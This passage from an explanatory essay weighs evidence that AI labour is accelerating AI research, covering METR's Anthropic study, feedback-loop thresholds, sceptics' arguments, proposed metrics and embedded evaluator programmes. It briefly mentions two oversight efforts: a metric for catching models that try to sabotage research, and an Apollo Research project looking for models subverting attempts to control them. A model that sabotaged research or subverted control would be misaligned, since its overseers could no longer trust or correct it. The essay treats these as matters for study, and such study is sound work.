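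Even so, this is the strongest evidence that AI research labour makes progress faster. It measures progress itself, and Mowshowitz says that the METR team that produced it had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The report also shows that personal productivity can rise much more than the pace of progress. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Even if they are accurate, they are consistent with a 1.7-fold speedup in progress. Amdahl's law gives that result if AI makes people 12 times as fast at a little under half of the research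 process and doesn't help with the rest.

### How strong the feedback loop is

A company can double its pace without starting the runaway loop that Forethought describes. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter test, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Progress must keep getting faster because AI systems improve, even if the company adds no people, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

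(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from AI ability) × (AI ability gained from efficiency) > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the first, the effect of research effort on efficiency, to about 1 because both have been tripling each year. For the third, the effect of efficiency on capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tripling of efficiency is worth about seven points. They had almost no evidence about the second, the effect of capability on research productivity, so they calculated how large it would have to be for one tripling of efficiency to lead to another. Each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%, so that seven points would roughly triple research effort and therefore efficiency.

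They compare this threshold with what Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. If AI has since made engineers four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Tripling efficiency would then less than double research effort, and the acceleration would fade.

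Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, and research output rises less than engineers' productivity because labour is only one of the inputs. On the other hand, the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point. If productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's latest internal model, the loop would pass the threshold as long as the models were less than about 4.5 points apart.

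The conclusion also depends on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. A newer estimate, which the paper also lists, is that efficiency improves tenfold each year, counting all stages of training. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the reported 9% exceeds it. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, as OpenAI's spending on coding models suggests, the threshold rises again. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

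A loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This could happen because AI workers may be good at improving only some parts of AI software. For example, if the calculations on a chip already run at half of their maximum efficiency, AI workers can at most double that efficiency. Once they reach that limit, overall progress depends on the parts they can't improve.

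They also think it plausible that progress will first accelerate in a narrow set of abilities, such as writing faster training code, while AI systems remain less effective at making major breakthroughs. This possibility concerns the quality of AI work and is close to what Lambert expects. But a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn much more efficiently, and so gain broader abilities.

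*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold for self-sustaining improvement with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. A company can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and it can also progress very rapidly without passing 1, so visible acceleration doesn't prove that the improvement can sustain itself. The length of each cycle also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and argues that researchers have neglected it. If a better model takes six months to train and put to work, it can't start helping with the next model until those six months have passed.

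### Ramez Naam's case and the replies

Naam's estimate, published in September, is that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Using figures from engineers' reports, Cunningham and colleagues put the shortfall at less than a factor of two, but their second method gives a result much closer to Naam's. It starts from older studies, which imply that one extra point on Epoch's index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of a model. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers gives the gain in research effort. If that share were a tenth, each point would add 1.5 to 3%, a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. Outsiders have no good data on this share, which is probably rising quickly.

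Naam also argues that real AI research is much harder for models than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's data for the first seven months of 2026, the models working without help reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. He uses a rule of thumb that links Epoch's index to METR's time horizons to calculate that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks of about 4 hours at the same success rate, 16 times as long as in OpenAI's data. The AI 2027 scenario implied 11 hours by July, 44 times as long as in that data.

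Naam acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while an OpenAI researcher may step in because she forgot to mention something or changed her mind. Researchers may also have given the models harder 15-minute tasks as the models improved, which would hide progress over the year. But a 16-fold gap is a lot for these differences to explain. The gap is direct evidence for the sceptical thesis because it concerns how well AI systems do the work itself. Naam's other main arguments, that returns to research diminish and that each further acceleration needs exponentially more compute and money, would also apply to human researchers.

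Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating. METR's report is a strong reply to that, since he had only public data and much of the acceleration is in unreleased models. It is a weaker reply to his estimate of the loop, because a company that suddenly gets a lot of useful AI labour could double its speed once and stay well below the threshold.

Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics, expects progress to speed up radically once AI matches the best researchers. If he is right, Naam's estimate describes today's models and may be out of date within a year or two. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in ideas, compute or data over the next 12 months, which gives Patel's view some support. But METR has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Noahpinion describes a follow-up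 in which Naam argues that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe.

### Fast progress with people still deciding

METR's finding is weak evidence against the sceptical thesis, because a speedup of 1.7 doesn't require much from AI workers. By Amdahl's law, they could achieve it by doing 42% of the work instantly and contributing nothing to the rest. Coding and running experiments could easily make up that share. A fivefold speedup would be more informative, because AI workers would have to take over at least 80% of the work, unless something else, such as compute, had also changed.

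Even that could leave the most valuable decisions to people. If choosing ideas, doubting results and abandoning failed approaches take up a tenth of researchers' time, AI workers could make progress almost ten times as fast by doing the rest, while people still made all of those decisions. The researcher in the near-copies project would spend all day on them, and her company would have even more reason to want the best person it could find for the job.

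## Which measurements would tell the two views apart

The acceleration at Anthropic hasn't settled the argument, because it is consistent with both views, as is most other evidence so far. Sceptics expect AI workers to do well on automatically graded tasks, so new records on those tasks don't count against their view. Proponents expect companies to train engineering skills first and judgement later, which would explain why AI workers might do poor open-ended research until shortly before they become good at it.

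A result should change our minds only if one side thought it more likely than the other did. Suppose sceptics had given a 95% chance that an AI worker would fail a shadow evaluation, and proponents 70%. If the worker failed, someone who started out undecided should raise her estimate of the chance that the sceptics are right from 50% to only 58%. A high score that both sides had thought equally likely shouldn't change her estimate at all.

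### Why experts read the same data differently

The CSET workshop of July 2025 lasted a day and a half and included people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. In its January 2026 report, CSET says that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds. It describes four:

- AI does a growing share of the research, and the productivity gain rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. Any bottleneck soon gives way.
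- AI does a growing share of the research, but the improvements are too small to produce further ones, and abilities level off early.
- AI automates only some activities, such as coding, and the rest limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law.
- People keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

Lambert's position is closest to the third and Narayanan's to the fourth. All four predict that at first AI will do more of the work and researchers will get somewhat more done.

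Each side can also explain away results that seem to support the other. In CSET's example, the models of 2025 had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic might see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could answer that the models only needed better software tools. When AI automates more tasks, a sceptic can say that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and grade, so rapid progress on them only brings the next obstacle closer.

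This is why CSET doubts that new data will settle the dispute. The doubt seems justified for evidence about broad trends. It applies less to an experiment if both sides write down their predictions beforehand, because neither can then choose an explanation to suit the result.

The workshop participants still wanted more data. One suggestion was to arrange research skills as a ladder with four rungs: software engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting a research strategy. CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and it warns that we may see little progress there until shortly before full automation. It suggests measuring how long AI systems take to climb from each rung to the next. Outside organisations could do this, but a forecast based on those times would be wrong if the last step were much larger than the others, as sceptics believe.

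### Metrics that companies could collect

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics. Three of them mainly concern the oversight of AI systems, such as how often a company would catch a model that tried to sabotage its research. The table covers the other 11 and combines two that are related. The predictions are inferences from the two views, since the paper doesn't test the metrics against them.

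| What to measure | Who could collect it | Proponents expect | Sceptics expect | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of research skill | Anyone with access to the models | Rapid gains, eventually in choosing ideas too | Rapid gains mainly on gradable tasks | Models may have seen the answers in training |
| Results of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | Companies or outside researchers | AI-only teams catch up with mixed teams | Mixed teams stay ahead on open-ended work | The gap depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
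| Compute needed to reach a fixed ability | Companies, and outsiders roughly | A faster and faster fall | Perhaps a faster fall, with people choosing the ideas | It doesn't show who or what caused the improvement |
| Researchers' estimates of their own gains | Companies, by survey | Large gains in all kinds of work | Large gains in coding, small ones in judgement | People misjudge their gains |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as which run to scale up | Companies, when someone approves the decision | People adopt AI recommendations almost unchanged | AI supplies analysis and people decide | Researchers may understate AI's part, and the decisions may be bad |
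| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with tracking software | Less and less time on choosing and checking | Choosing and checking fill the day | Software misses thinking done away from the screen |
| Defects in AI work, by amount of human review | Companies | Unreviewed work becomes as sound as reviewed work | Unreviewed analyses keep containing serious mistakes | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
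| Number and seniority of researchers | Companies, and outsiders from public profiles | An eventual fall | Continued demand, especially for the best | Demand for people may rise until just before full automation |
| Share of compute and money that goes to AI labour | Companies, and outsiders roughly | A steep rise | Also a rise, because AI does the engineering | Companies may waste cheap labour, or prices may change |
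| What AI workers may do without approval | Companies | Permission to start large experiments | Permission for routine actions only | Approval may be a formality |

Several rows in the table barely separate the two views. A company would spend more on AI labour whether AI workers were brilliant scientists or only fast programmers. The comparison of teams is much more useful, because it shows whether people still add anything. But Chan and colleagues warn that people are expensive to recruit and vary in skill, so results from different years are hard to compare.

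Records of researchers' time could test Narayanan's prediction about interstitial work. A company could list everything its researchers do in 2026, using something like Epoch AI's sixty tasks, and make a new list two years later. If AI workers had taken over the old tasks and researchers were busy with tasks that weren't on the first list, that would support his prediction. It would be evidence against it if researchers were mostly waiting for results or approving them unread. The new tasks would have to matter, though, because a company could keep its staff busy with unimportant work.

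Most of these metrics also record automation only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate almost everything while one human activity, such as setting research directions, held back progress. Automating that activity would speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics, so even a company with excellent records could get little warning.

### Varying the workers and the compute

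A company could run an experiment instead of waiting for records to accumulate. It could randomly assign different amounts of compute to research teams, some made up of people, some of AI workers and some of both. This would measure how easily labour can replace compute, which estimates from company spending have not settled.

An experiment would have to change the amount of labour by a large factor to tell the two views apart. In the formula from the previous section, doubling the labour raises research input 1.33-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and 1.41-fold if it is 1, a difference too small for any realistic experiment to detect. The difference would be much larger with ten times the labour.

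Few companies can hire ten times as many researchers for an experiment, but they can learn as much by cutting a team's compute to a tenth, because the formula depends on the ratio of labour to compute. Research input would then fall by 82% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by 68% if it is 1.

Comparing types of team tests the sceptical thesis more directly. A team with plenty of compute can try everything, so poor judgement barely reduces its output. With a tenth of the compute, it must choose which experiments to run. If sceptics are right about judgement, the same cut in compute should reduce the output of AI-only teams by a larger share than that of human teams. If AI workers have learned to choose well, or can make up for poor choices by thinking longer about each experiment, they should lose no larger a share than human teams do.

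Only an AI company could run this experiment at the scale that matters, though a university could try it with small models. A short experiment would probably exaggerate the effect of losing compute, because teams used to plentiful compute need time to adapt. Human-only teams may also be hard to form, because METR found that many software developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### Who had the idea?

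CSET suggests recording the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. It also suggests comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI with the compute used for those designed mainly by people, which would show how much a company's leaders trust AI systems' research taste. The first measurement is better because that trust could be misplaced.

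The record must also include rejected ideas, because a list of adopted ideas doesn't show how many were tested. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas from AI workers and 100 from its researchers, and adopts 20 of the AI workers' ideas and 10 of the researchers'. AI workers then supplied two-thirds of the adopted ideas, which a proponent could cite as evidence that they contribute more than people, but only 2% of their ideas worked, compared with 10% of the researchers'. If every test used the same amount of compute, the AI workers' ideas took ten times as much compute to produce twice as many improvements.

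The measurements must also include the size of each improvement. According to CSET, some companies already measure how much compute an improvement saves. They could also retrain a model without the improvement and see how much worse it performs. Proponents would expect AI workers' share of the largest improvements to approach their share of the small ones. Lambert would expect AI workers to find many small improvements and hardly any of the largest.

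Deciding who had an idea can be hard. In the near-copies project, the researcher suspected that repeated text was harmful, but an AI worker might have suggested the filter's threshold, and a colleague might have mentioned near-copies at lunch. A company could record separately who raised the question, who designed the decisive experiment and who noticed the fault in the test. It would have to do so at the time, because people tend to remember a successful idea as their own.

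### An illustration: fifty areas, three proposals each

Another weakness of records from ordinary work is that researchers may give AI workers the duller problems. A blind comparison of proposals avoids this. It is also better than giving each side one large budget, where a single lucky result could decide the outcome. The numbers here are invented.

A company picks 50 research areas, such as data filtering. In each area, a leading researcher, an ordinary researcher and an AI worker each propose one project. The researchers each get a week, and the AI worker gets $10,000 of compute, roughly what a week of a researcher's time might cost. The AI worker may generate thousands of ideas and submit its favourite, as it could in a real job. An editor rewrites all 150 proposals in the same style.

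Engineers who don't know where the proposals came from then carry them out with help from AI workers. Each project gets $50,000 of compute for experiments and another $50,000 for a test on a larger model, using measures everyone agreed on beforehand. After the first results, each proposer may send one page of further instructions through the editor. Without this step, the engineers might have dropped the near-copy filter after its first, misleading score, and the study would not have measured part of what makes a researcher valuable.

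The compute for the projects costs $15 million. The researchers' time, the AI workers' proposals and ten engineers for three months add roughly $3 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The projects' total of roughly $18 million would be less than 2% of either sum.

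To see what the study could detect, measure value in standard deviations of the value of ideas, as in the earlier example of picking one idea out of a hundred. Suppose the difference between two projects in the same area has a standard deviation of 1.5, including luck in the experiments. With n areas, the standard error of the average difference is 1.5/√n. The smallest true difference that the study would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is about 2.8 standard errors:

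D = 2.8 × 1.5/√n = 4.2/√n

| Areas | Projects | Compute for the projects | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | $7.5 million | 0.84 |
| 50 | 150 | $15 million | 0.59 |
| 100 | 300 | $30 million | 0.42 |
| 200 | 600 | $60 million | 0.30 |

In the earlier example, the better judge's favourite idea was worth 0.75 more than the weaker judge's. A study of 50 areas would detect a gap that large about 94% of the time. If the AI workers' and leading researchers' projects came out exactly equal, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −0.42 to 0.42. That result would rule out a human lead of 0.75 but not one of 0.4, so the company should decide in advance how small a gap counts as a match.

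Comparing AI workers with both ordinary and leading researchers separates claims that sceptics often conflate. Lambert would expect the AI workers to come close to the ordinary researchers but fall short of the leading ones. A proponent who thinks AI workers are almost ready would expect them to come close to both. If they fell well short of the ordinary researchers, even Lambert would have been too optimistic. The study would test Narayanan's view less well, because asking for a proposal already turns part of the job into a specified task.

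The averages could also hide the most important difference, which is how often each group proposes a breakthrough. If one in 50 of the leading researchers' proposals were a breakthrough, a study of 50 areas would have a 36% chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 150 areas. A $100,000 project also couldn't include a bet as large as training GPT-3, and Lambert thinks human intuition matters most for bets like that.

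A company may have only ten leading researchers, who would each have to write five proposals. Proposals by the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so the smallest detectable difference would be somewhat larger than in the table.

One round would cover only one generation of models, so the company should repeat the study with each new generation. Each round should use new areas, because a later model might have learned the old results in training. Proponents would have to say beforehand by which generation they expect the gap to close. Otherwise they could answer every failure by saying the jump in ability is still to come.

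### Getting access to the evidence

AI companies hold most of the data and have an interest in what it shows. They have a reason to exaggerate automation, because they want to impress investors, but they also have reasons to play it down, such as the fear of government intervention that Chan and colleagues mention. A comparison of teams could embarrass a company either way. If people still added a lot, the company's claims about AI agents would look exaggerated, and if they added nothing, the public might worry about unemployment or loss of control.

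Tests of public models may also become less informative. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports on interviews with AI researchers. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research as public products, only four expected them to. Field proposes that the US government run a standing programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies.

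METR's study of Anthropic is the closest any outsider has come to the necessary data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the study took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews. It also reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi.

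More access would not necessarily have settled the matter. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the company's report and a lot of other internal data, but concluded only that the mid-July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. This supports CSET's pessimism about interpreting records and is a good reason to run experiments instead.

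In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like that of employees. METR's study began well before that promise and is separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced by ETV Bharat. McCandlish also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed.

Anthropic has since started to keep its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Model architecture is off limits to them. That would leave a serious gap in any record of adopted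 ideas, because some of the most valuable ideas in AI research, such as the transformer, have been new architectures.

OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They will study how well OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Neither project would compare AI workers' research with people's.

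The conditions on assessors' access would also make such a comparison difficult, because messages and casual conversations are often the only record of who first had an idea. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic, Sydney Von Arx, who says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

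The embedded evaluators therefore appear to have provided no public evidence yet on whether AI workers contribute as much as human researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has separately released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity is calculated from a model's loss, so the data may help outsiders track the pace of progress, but not identify who or what is responsible for it.

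The study of 50 areas would suit an embedded evaluator well. The evaluator could keep the list of who wrote each proposal, watch the engineers work and check the final measurements. The company could then publish the average differences, their confidence intervals and the predictions each side had made, without describing any project. The evaluator would need to have no other business with the company, which would probably exclude Accenture, since Tom's Guide reports that it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.
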